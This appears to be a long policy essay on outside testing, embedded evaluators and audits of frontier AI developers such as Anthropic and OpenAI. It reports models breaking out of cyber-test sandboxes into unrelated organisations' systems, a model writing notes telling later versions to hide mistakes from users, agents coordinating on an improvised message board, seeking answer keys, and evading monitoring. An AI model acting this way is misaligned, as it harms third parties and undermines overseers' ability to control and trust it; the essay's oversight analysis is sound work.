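Outside testing can be dangerous. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic had weakened the models' safeguards for the tests, and a misconfigured outside test environment let them reach the internet. On 4 August AISI reported that one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a cybersecurity test. The Japanese technology site ITmedia covers both disclosures in *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘*.

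SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* describes a fourth incident, from January, that Anthropic found later. An early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6, which had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access, was trying to break into a practice target and accidentally disabled it by giving it a duplicate network address. The model tried eight times to leave the exercise, but couldn't. It then found a machine belonging to an unrelated organisation and took it for part of the exercise. It used a password it found there to gain administrator access and viewed one person's private information.

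An outside company, Irregular, built the evaluations in all four incidents. Removing the safeguards is the right way to measure what a model can do, but it makes any mistake in the test environment much more serious. ITmedia reports that Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to check that a sandbox is secure before they start and to watch the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic in real time. The evaluators must also state the permitted targets and network boundaries in the prompt.

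Someone at the developer has to confirm that evaluators do this. A catastrophic-risk team that commissions such tests is well placed to inspect them. If each domain lead hires testers separately, the cyber lead may learn from a mistake like this without the biology lead, who also has to switch safeguards off, ever hearing about it.

### Reviewing a developer's risk report

METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. Under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic issues a report every three to six months. But the newsletter writer thezvi notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic committed only to "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive, public outside reviews.

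Outside reviewers may see more of a developer's reports than the public does. Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts of a 2025 pilot report on sabotage by AI models, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). When METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, it received a version with five passages that were withheld from the public. A reviewer who has read the withheld text can tell the public whether it would change the report's conclusion.

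METR's May 2026 review shows that a careful outside reader can find flaws in a developer's risk report. In February, Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research and development in any field, based partly on an internal survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) objected that the survey's sample was too small, its questions too coarse and its framing poor, and that earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research long before it automated the work completely.

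METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. The weakness of Anthropic's evidence matters for later models, because a weak method that happens to give the right answer for a safe model may also give a reassuring answer for a dangerous one.

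METR wrote two versions of its review, the second covering changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. It handled the report on Opus 4.6 in the same way, reviewing drafts of 11 February and 3 March and expecting the public version to be close to the March draft (METR, 2026). The reviews therefore seem to have led Anthropic to revise its text. METR kept its original verdicts on the record, so readers can compare the two versions. Neither document shows that Anthropic changed how it used a model.

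In August, Anthropic published another risk report, with chapters on misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated R&D, and chemical and biological weapons. METR reviewed the misalignment chapter in October. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi covered what was probably this review under the headline "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low". If so, METR had again accepted Anthropic's conclusion but not the reasoning behind it.

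The November review of the R&D chapter was less favorable to Anthropic. Anthropic had reported in August that its models had not yet sped up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR, which had seen internal test scores and interviewed researchers, estimated that progress had roughly doubled in speed, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold. The gap METR had pointed out in the argument in May was now the main point of dispute.

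Responding for Anthropic, co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions, defended the heavy redactions, and promised new safety and security measures and an analysis of where the company stood against its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic thus publicly committed to reassessing the threshold in response to the review, but did not say it had crossed it.

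The chemical and biological chapter went to SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that had already published a pilot review of the previous report. SecureBio was still reviewing the chapter in mid-October, according to Reuters. It had the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access, so its assignment was narrow and it could not publish without the company's approval. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards.

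The value of an outside review also depends on the question the reviewer has to answer, as SecureBio's assignment shows. The Next Web reports that Anthropic had changed its threshold for novel weapons from AI that could "significantly help" people trying to build them to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In the August report, Anthropic accepted that its models might give such people significant help, but concluded that they did not meet the new threshold. A reviewer could find that conclusion sound and still think the old threshold was better. For the review to be worth much, SecureBio would need to be free to discuss the choice of threshold as well.

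These reviews also come late. METR's verdict on the February report appeared in May, when Opus 4.6 was already in use, and its verdicts on the August report appeared in October and November. At the pace of releases that Gomez and colleagues cited, a review may arrive as the next model is about to ship. It can then improve the argument for that next model, but it is too late to affect the release of the model it covers. A developer that wanted a check before release would have to give the reviewer a draft of the argument while the model was still in testing.

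### The Frontier Risk Report

In January 2025, METR argued that testing before public deployment was not an adequate framework, since a model can be dangerous earlier. It therefore decided to assess companies instead of individual releases. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a 2026 pilot that assessed the risk from AI agents working inside the companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the process.

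From 16 February to 16 March, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was going. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR published a single public report in May. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made small corrections and additions.

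The companies had no right to approve the public report as a whole. This was better than the arrangement for GPT-5.6 Sol a month later, under which OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on confidential information. METR said in June that it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the company would check only for confidential material, and that METR had not changed its conclusions or tone. It also warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

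METR listed weaknesses in the pilot. Any company could have left without public notice until it approved the use of its information, so one that disliked its private report could have dropped out without readers knowing it had taken part. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, but METR alone judged what was important.

METR also held back some unflattering claims that it considered neither solid nor relevant enough, and it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. It acknowledged that its need for good relations with them had affected such decisions. According to METR's *Featured Research*, companies including Anthropic and OpenAI give it access and free use of their models.

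METR probably could not have persuaded four rival companies to hand over this much information on harsher terms, at least the first time. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) called periodic assessment of a company much more promising for misalignment than assessing one model at release. METR tentatively planned to repeat the process in late 2026. Regular assessment makes more sense for internal use, which can start months before a release. But it would still miss a dangerous model that a company trained the week after the assessors left, so it cannot replace tests tied to each new model.

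Voluntary outside testing also does not help with developers that decline to take part. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its v3.2 model in December 2025, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found no mention in the model's documentation of safety testing before release. DeepSeek may have tested the model without saying so. But v3.2 has open weights, so anyone can download and run it, and DeepSeek could not recall it if an outsider later found a serious danger. Outside testing before release is most valuable for models like this, but nobody could require DeepSeek to allow it.

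### Who acts on the finding?

METR doesn't answer to anyone at OpenAI and gathered much of its own evidence on GPT-5.6 Sol, but it is unclear whether its finding reached anyone who could stop the deployment. The only recipients METR named were the communications and legal staff who approved its text, and such staff don't normally decide whether a model is safe.

Part of the result was easy to use because METR had given an opinion on a threshold in OpenAI's own framework, which the SAG could compare with the company's Capabilities Report. Since July, the self-improvement lead has been the obvious person to receive such a result. The cheating is harder to assign to one person because it affects every domain. A model that looks for the answer key can spoil a biology test as easily as a coding test, and in a hacking test it may attack whatever blocks its access to the key.

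Something close to this happened within weeks, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. METR had published its evaluation on 26 June, the day before OpenAI's responders advised that the cyber test behind the break-in could continue. Kumari describes models that had become focused on solving the evaluation and tried to get information about it. The incident involved an unreleased model, so METR's result did not apply to it directly, but METR had described much the same behaviour. There is no public sign that anyone at OpenAI had used METR's finding to change how it ran its cyber tests.

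OpenAI still had its Preparedness team at the time, so having a team did not guarantee that anyone would act. But without one, a warning that involves more than one domain has no obvious recipient below Jain.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could fill some of this gap. It can demand an outside review of a risk report, but had not done so when The Next Web examined the August report. A reviewer commissioned by the trust would presumably report to the people who elect Anthropic's directors, whereas the reviewers Anthropic has invited so far could only persuade or embarrass the company.

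OpenAI has also handled outside advice more openly for gpt-oss, an open-weight model, than it did for GPT-5.6 Sol. In October 2025 METR published its recommendations on OpenAI's Preparedness experiments for gpt-oss, together with what OpenAI had done in response. Any developer could make this standard by specifying in each tester's contract who receives the findings and how soon they must reply in writing. If OpenAI's contract with METR had named Kolter, the SSC's chair, as a recipient, he could have read all three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol before the lawyers finished reviewing the public version.

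## Outside evaluators working inside the company

After testing GPT-5.6 Sol, METR warned that outsiders need deep access to a developer's systems to tell an honest model from one that hides its misbehaviour. In September 2026 two developers promised that kind of access. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay urging the industry to slow down, and committed his company to hosting independent evaluators. Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI that day, according to thezvi. He promised evaluators "employee-like access" (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

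An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside the company with access to its internal systems and staff. In October, Anthropic announced an arrangement that comes fairly close to what Altman described. The arrangements OpenAI announced in November are much more limited.

### What evaluators can learn from the inside

Someone who tests a model through an API sees only how the finished model handles the tasks they think to set. Training records can contain warning signs that the finished model no longer shows. During its training at OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol started writing notes that told later versions of itself to hide mistakes and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. An evaluator with the training records could find when this started and check whether the training had rewarded it. OpenAI published this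 finding itself, but outsiders can't know what a developer has found and not published.

Incident logs are useful for a similar reason. When METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in late June, OpenAI's agents had been writing to each other on an improvised message board for more than six weeks. Nobody could have discovered that by sending tasks to the model. An evaluator reading OpenAI's security alerts might have asked about the message board before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

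Staff can explain what isn't in the records, such as why a team stopped running a test or which results no one at the company trusts. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots.

METR published its approach to risk assessment on 14 October. It proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. METR accepts that a developer may remove confidential material from a report, but it wants the right to tell readers that this has happened and whether its findings depended significantly on the removed material. According to Mother Jones, METR said evaluators experimenting on unreleased models should ideally have the same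 access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

### Anthropic's agreement with METR

The day after METR published its approach, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment.

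METR can publish what it finds about Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices without the company's approval. Anthropic can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can dispute them in public as long as it doesn't reveal the withheld information. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits to the team. The restriction on architecture could matter for safety, because much of METR's work depends on reading a model's reasoning. METR would want to know if a change in architecture led a model to do more of that reasoning without writing it down.

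Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wanted to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. It is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators at the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, need approval to publish. Those at the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. METR is the only evaluator at the top tier so far. Anthropic describes its other partnerships, including one with the consultancy Accenture, as early-stage.

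Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators station inspectors permanently inside the largest banks. The comparison fits the evaluators' access but not their authority, because a bank can't choose its examiners or ask them to leave, whereas Anthropic chose METR. Because Anthropic grants this access voluntarily, it can also narrow it when the agreement comes up for renewal. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, though a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

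Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR does well on financial independence because it takes no payment for risk assessments and is funded by donations. In August, it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. But it needs developers' cooperation, because without access it has nothing to assess.

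### OpenAI's pilots

OpenAI tried a small version of embedding before Altman made his pledge. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and another safety non-profit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to examine the company's system for monitoring its agents. They could read internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI had them escorted on site and gave them devices that never left the building, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

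With access to the code, the researchers found several vulnerabilities that OpenAI's own staff had missed, including ways for agents to avoid monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, and they could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. The pilot was useful to OpenAI, but the public must rely on the company's own account of the fixes.

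On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors for a first phase of embedded assessments. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice. It has divided the question into four claims:

- training did not give models an incentive to subvert their safeguards;
- strong tests and red teaming do not bring out such behaviour;
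- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- the reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable.

This is a good way to set out an assessment because it shows how the claims depend on each other. If the fourth claim is false, a clean record of internal use is weak evidence of safety, since a model could have misbehaved without anyone noticing.

Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will examine how well OpenAI's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting the reward without doing the task as intended). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including any that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was narrower than METR had proposed. A second, broader assessment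 of the monitoring system still depended on the two organisations agreeing what it would cover.

The fourth assessor, Goodfire, studies the internal workings of models. Its terms are vaguer than the others', and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some of them. Thezvi thought this looked much like contract work, and relayed a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Goodfire may well make OpenAI's models safer, but helping the builders debug a training run is first-line work.

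| Terms | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing since October | Four months | Six weeks from early December | Not announced |
| Headcount | Six | Six | Not announced | Not announced |
| Systems | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessors can use | Code, data, training results and checkpoints, for agreed claims, models and periods | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, past transcripts and safety case documents | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run |
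| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages them | Only with people OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest names | Only with people OpenAI has approved | None mentioned |
| Choice of assessors | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose Apollo | OpenAI chose Transluce and approves each team member | OpenAI chose METR |
| Redaction rights | Narrow categories, which METR can dispute publicly | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Not announced |
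| Publication | No approval needed | Two reports | One report, on released models only | Not announced |
| Route to the board | None announced | None announced | Full report goes to the SSC, which Transluce can also contact directly | None announced |

The terms for Transluce are the most detailed, because it published them itself. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce can ask for more access as it works and that OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish each request, whether OpenAI agreed, and how that affected its conclusions. This gives OpenAI a reason to agree, since readers will see any refusals.

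The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious restriction. An unreleased model took part in the Hugging Face break-in. If Transluce found similar behaviour in another such model, it could tell the SSC, which will receive the complete, unredacted findings, but it could not tell the public. Public accounts of Anthropic's agreement with METR mention nothing comparable. That agreement gives METR much better access and more freedom to publish.

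None of the four assessors appears to have published results by 4 December 2026. Transluce was due to start work only in December and plans a longer assessment with OpenAI in early 2027.

### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

The best evidence so far of what deep access can achieve comes from METR's assessment of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help even more, dangerous capabilities could arrive sooner than a developer's safeguards. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's internal capabilities were growing faster than before and how much of any acceleration was due to AI.

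METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people on the work, held around fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff, and examined data on benchmark scores, computing, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR also saw scores for models that Anthropic had not released. Three of these had finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

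The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR estimated that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

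METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but stressed that this was very uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It gave little weight to informal Slack polls in which employees using the latest internal model estimated that AI made them around 12 times as productive. Employees had put little effort into their answers, and one person's faster coding doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. In May METR had criticised Anthropic for relying on a weak survey that suggested low risk, and it was right to be just as sceptical of a poll that suggested higher risk.

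METR acknowledged other weaknesses in the estimate. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real progress. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look faster by comparison. METR saw no evidence of major obstacles to further progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident in that conclusion, and its understanding of possible obstacles had changed several times during the work.

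METR's access also exposed a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report for August. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a ratio of 1.97.

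This matters because a factor of two was the early-warning threshold in Anthropic's own policy. Both versions supported the statement that Anthropic had probably not crossed it, but only the private one showed how close the company was and how unsure it was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, as Anthropic had claimed, but that they had plausibly crossed the threshold by then. METR also thought the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

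The interviews and the unreleased models' scores are better examples than the document comparison of what working inside Anthropic added. An outsider can compare two documents without working there, and METR had seen unredacted drafts from Anthropic before. In a technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model, Anthropic had given an acceleration of 1.7. METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models.

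### Were the redactions narrow?

Readers of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) can see very little of the evidence behind it. The assessment opens by stating that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

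METR could share its broadest conclusions about risk freely, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure which was right. This ambiguity makes the redactions more harmful, because readers could reasonably have trusted METR to report clear evidence correctly, but they can't judge how it weighed ambiguous evidence they haven't seen. According to thezvi, the redacted material included the analysis of possible bottlenecks, where METR was least sure of its view.

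Three weeks earlier, Anthropic had promised that redactions would be narrow. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who responded to the assessment, said in a statement carried by ETV Bharat that this work had begun well before the embedding agreement and was separate from it. The October promise covered a different project, so Anthropic didn't break it. However, METR's work continued for two weeks after Anthropic announced the agreement, and the company could have applied the narrower redaction rules to the report.

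It is harder to say whether those rules would have kept the evidence public. According to press accounts, Anthropic can remove customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. McCandlish said the company had not wanted to share exactly what was driving the speed-up, because this was commercially sensitive and could give others a "roadmap". Some of that may concern architecture, but computing figures or benchmark scores would not normally fall into any of the three categories. There may be other categories, however, because CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* introduces these three with "such as". In its October announcement, Anthropic gave computing and training information as examples of what it could not share publicly.

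The main test of the October agreement will be the first METR report under it that contains something Anthropic would rather keep from its competitors. Readers should get most of the evidence if the company applies the categories as the press described them. But if it treats any fact about training as an architectural detail, the promise will mean little, although METR would still be free to object publicly.

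McCandlish's argument for secrecy has some merit, because a detailed account of how to speed up AI research could worsen the danger METR was investigating. But secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead over its rivals, and outsiders can't tell which motive explains a particular redaction. It would help if a second evaluator read the full text and publicly confirmed or disputed METR's interpretation, which wouldn't give competitors anything to copy.

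### Six days and too many records

In July and August, two people from METR and one from another non-profit investigated OpenAI after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI first let them work on site for two days and later invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They published their report, which had the word "brief" in its title, on 26 August.

Three people working on site for six days can do at most 18 person-days of work. The team had so many records to review that it left much of the analysis to AI agents, which it described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One member, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident, very hard to understand or missing key details. He also admitted that the team lacked good ways to work out what many agents acting together were doing and why.

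The researchers deserve credit for being open about this, but it limits how far anyone can rely on the investigation. A finding that they confirmed in the original records is probably sound. An absence of findings is much harder to trust, because a careless reader, human or AI, can miss a single crucial message. If the agents that read the records resemble the agents that wrote them, they may also share the same blind spots.

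Researchers can estimate how many important messages the AI readers miss by planting some. They could write 50 suspicious messages, hide them among the real records and count how many the AI readers report. If the AI readers report 30, they miss about 40 per cent of messages like those, though messages from a model trying to hide something may be harder to spot. Checking a random sample by hand wouldn't solve the problem, because if one message in a thousand is important, a researcher who reads 200 will most likely find none and learn little about how many the AI readers missed.

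More time would help, but it won't remove the need to delegate. METR's study of research acceleration took two and a half people eleven weeks, or about 27 person-weeks, and mainly answered one question. At that rate, the six METR staff at Anthropic could answer roughly ten such questions in a year if they did nothing else. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expected the team to spend most of its capacity keeping up with internal documents. Krell's company sells security services, but his point rests on simple arithmetic. Six people can investigate only a few questions properly, so it matters a great deal who chooses the questions.

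### Objections to OpenAI's terms

Many AI safety researchers thought OpenAI's November programme fell far short of Altman's promise. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's, but it accepted the work as a first step. The most damaging restrictions limit what the assessors can learn from staff. Von Arx says only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees, which matches OpenAI's descriptions of the pilots. OpenAI promised Apollo and Transluce access to researchers who could provide context, but made no such promise when describing METR's assessment.

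Under Apollo's rules, Apollo has to inform OpenAI before its researchers can have a substantive conversation with an employee who is not on the approved list. If an engineer who is not on the list tells an Apollo researcher that a team dropped a test after a bad result, the engineer has to trust OpenAI not to hold it against them. Many people would keep quiet instead.

If the conversation does take place, Apollo can publish what it learned only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. When OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against rumours and misunderstandings, and readers would at least know from a public refusal where to look. But the rule works badly for information that exists only in someone's memory, and getting such information is one of the main reasons to talk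 to staff.

None of the assessors can read OpenAI's Slack. Employees write unusually candidly there because they are trying to get their work done rather than inform an assessor. Slack is also full of personal remarks and commercial plans, so a company has good reasons to hesitate before opening it to outsiders. OpenAI could let assessors search only the channels where staff discuss tests and incidents, which would give them most of the benefit of full access.

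Thezvi also objected that none of the four assessments verifies whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Apollo might establish that models have not attempted subversion, but nobody checks whether the SAG saw the reports it should have seen or whether staff followed the rule on pausing after an alarm. That would take a governance audit, which is the cheapest kind in the comparison by Gomez and colleagues but needs the meeting records and staff interviews that OpenAI has been most reluctant to share. METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader and covers the company's practices as well as its models.

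OpenAI told NPR that no standards currently exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, wrote that the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Her description seems fair for the training run METR reviewed, since few outsiders have ever examined records like these.

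The argument about standards is weaker. METR had published its proposals a month earlier, and Transluce will document its working conditions using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for such assessments. OpenAI could also see what Anthropic had agreed to in October. The industry may not have settled on a standard, but OpenAI had several examples to follow and chose less demanding terms.

Security worries explain part of the difference. AI companies fear that evaluators could take secrets to rivals, and METR works for several of these companies. But Altman knew of these worries when he promised employee-like access. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, wrote that in his last week he saw outside auditors bargaining over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why they were having those conversations after Altman's public commitment,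 and he said nobody had a good answer. Balesni has a grievance against the company, but the published terms support his account. OpenAI presents the pilots as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, and thezvi noticed that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's pledge.

These terms may improve. Nathan Calvin, whom thezvi quotes criticizing METR's narrow scope, thought the pilots were a reasonable first step. The planned follow-up with Transluce would cover how test results inform release decisions. If the 2027 agreements have the same approved lists and narrow questions, OpenAI will find it harder to call them a first step.

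### Which functions can an embedded evaluator take over?

Embedded evaluators are best at running tests and challenging the people who built the system. They can repeat a developer's experiment with the same tools, find the assumption behind a reassuring number, and say so without worrying about promotion. METR did this at Anthropic, and reviewers did the same for OpenAI's monitoring safeguard in a pilot review.

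Outside evaluators can choose which threats to examine only as far as their contract allows. At Anthropic, METR can follow a concern from one system to another. At OpenAI, each of the four assessors has a question agreed in advance, and all four questions concern how models behave or how the company monitors them. None of the four is assigned to assess whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, so the biology lead has no embedded counterpart.

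The same gap exists in combining results across domains. At Anthropic, METR studies autonomy and loss of control, while SecureBio reviews biology with much less access. It isn't clear that anyone outside the company sees both sets of findings in full. At OpenAI, the SSC could compare Transluce's complete report with the results from the company's own domain leads, but there is no announced plan to send the SSC the other three assessors' unredacted findings.

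An outside evaluator is useful for keeping a record because the company can't quietly rewrite a report the evaluator has published. But redactions can remove so much detail that a later investigator would need the original data, which the company would have to preserve.

No published agreement lets an embedded evaluator delay a release. At Anthropic, METR could publish a warning before a launch, which might embarrass the company into waiting, but only if METR had finished its work and redaction was quick. Transluce comes closest to a formal route because it can raise concerns directly with the SSC, which can halt a release. But its pilot covers the general quality of OpenAI's tests, and the agreement sets no deadline tying its findings to a particular model's launch.

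OpenAI could fix this without giving evaluators any power over its products. It could let any embedded evaluator ask the SSC for a pause of, say, five days, and agree not to release the model during that time unless the committee consented. An evaluator who found something alarming the night before a launch could then take it to the committee, though one who asked for pauses too often would lose the committee's trust.

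## Legally required audits and the independence of auditors

Embedded evaluators work at OpenAI and Anthropic because the companies invited them. From 2028, an Illinois law will require the largest developers to hire an outside auditor every year. An auditor has a narrower job than an evaluator, who can change the questions as the work goes on. The auditor judges whether what a company does matches a written standard.

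The value of an audit therefore depends largely on the standard it uses. Suppose a developer's framework requires the biology lead to test each model for help with pathogens, the cyber lead to test it for hacking, and the head of safety to sign both reports. An auditor who finds every report signed before release can confirm that the company followed its framework. The company passes even if nobody asked what a model could do with both abilities together, because the framework didn't require anyone to ask.

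Vague promises are also easier to keep, so an audit of compliance gives a company a reason to promise less unless somebody else sets a minimum. OpenAI wrote in November 2026 that its determinations "may be reviewed with" the SAG. No auditor could find a breach of that sentence, because it doesn't require a review. If OpenAI had written "must", any skipped review would be a breach.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue for a broader role for auditors. With deep access to non-public information, auditors would verify a developer's claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards, including industry best practice. They could therefore criticise the developer's framework itself. But the paper concedes that there are no agreed detailed criteria for frontier AI yet, and that existing laws generally require companies to have a safety policy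 but set few requirements for its quality.

### What Illinois requires

Illinois enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. Later that month, DLA Piper (2026) described it as the only US AI law that requires outside audits. The law applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the audit requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

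The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. This definition covers much smaller disasters than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does.

The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the final text, requires a developer to publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, the review of safeguards before a model goes to customers or into extensive internal use, and the risks of internal use itself. The auditor checks whether the developer has met these duties, so a company that publishes a good framework and ignores it should fail the audit.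 The developer must describe how it sets its capability thresholds, but it can choose their level.

The auditor's report has to assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the company has designated and empowered senior people to carry them out. This matters especially for a company without a catastrophic-risk team. At OpenAI, an auditor could ask what Saachi Jain can stop without Mia Glaese's agreement, and whether anyone below Jain has the job of reading the biology and cyber results together. The bill doesn't require a company to have such a person, but a signed report would record the answer, which outsiders have not been able to get so far.

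The auditor must also describe any material departure from the rules, explain the method, disclose conflicts of interest and name everyone who worked on the audit. The lead auditor signs the report. Brundage and colleagues cite research in which requiring a signature improved the results of financial audits.

Under the bill, auditors get all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company can require them to read the materials on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. The bill doesn't mention interviews with staff or tests of the model. An auditor could argue that good practice requires both, but a reluctant company could reply that "materials" means only documents. Losing the interviews and tests would seriously weaken an audit of what people actually did.

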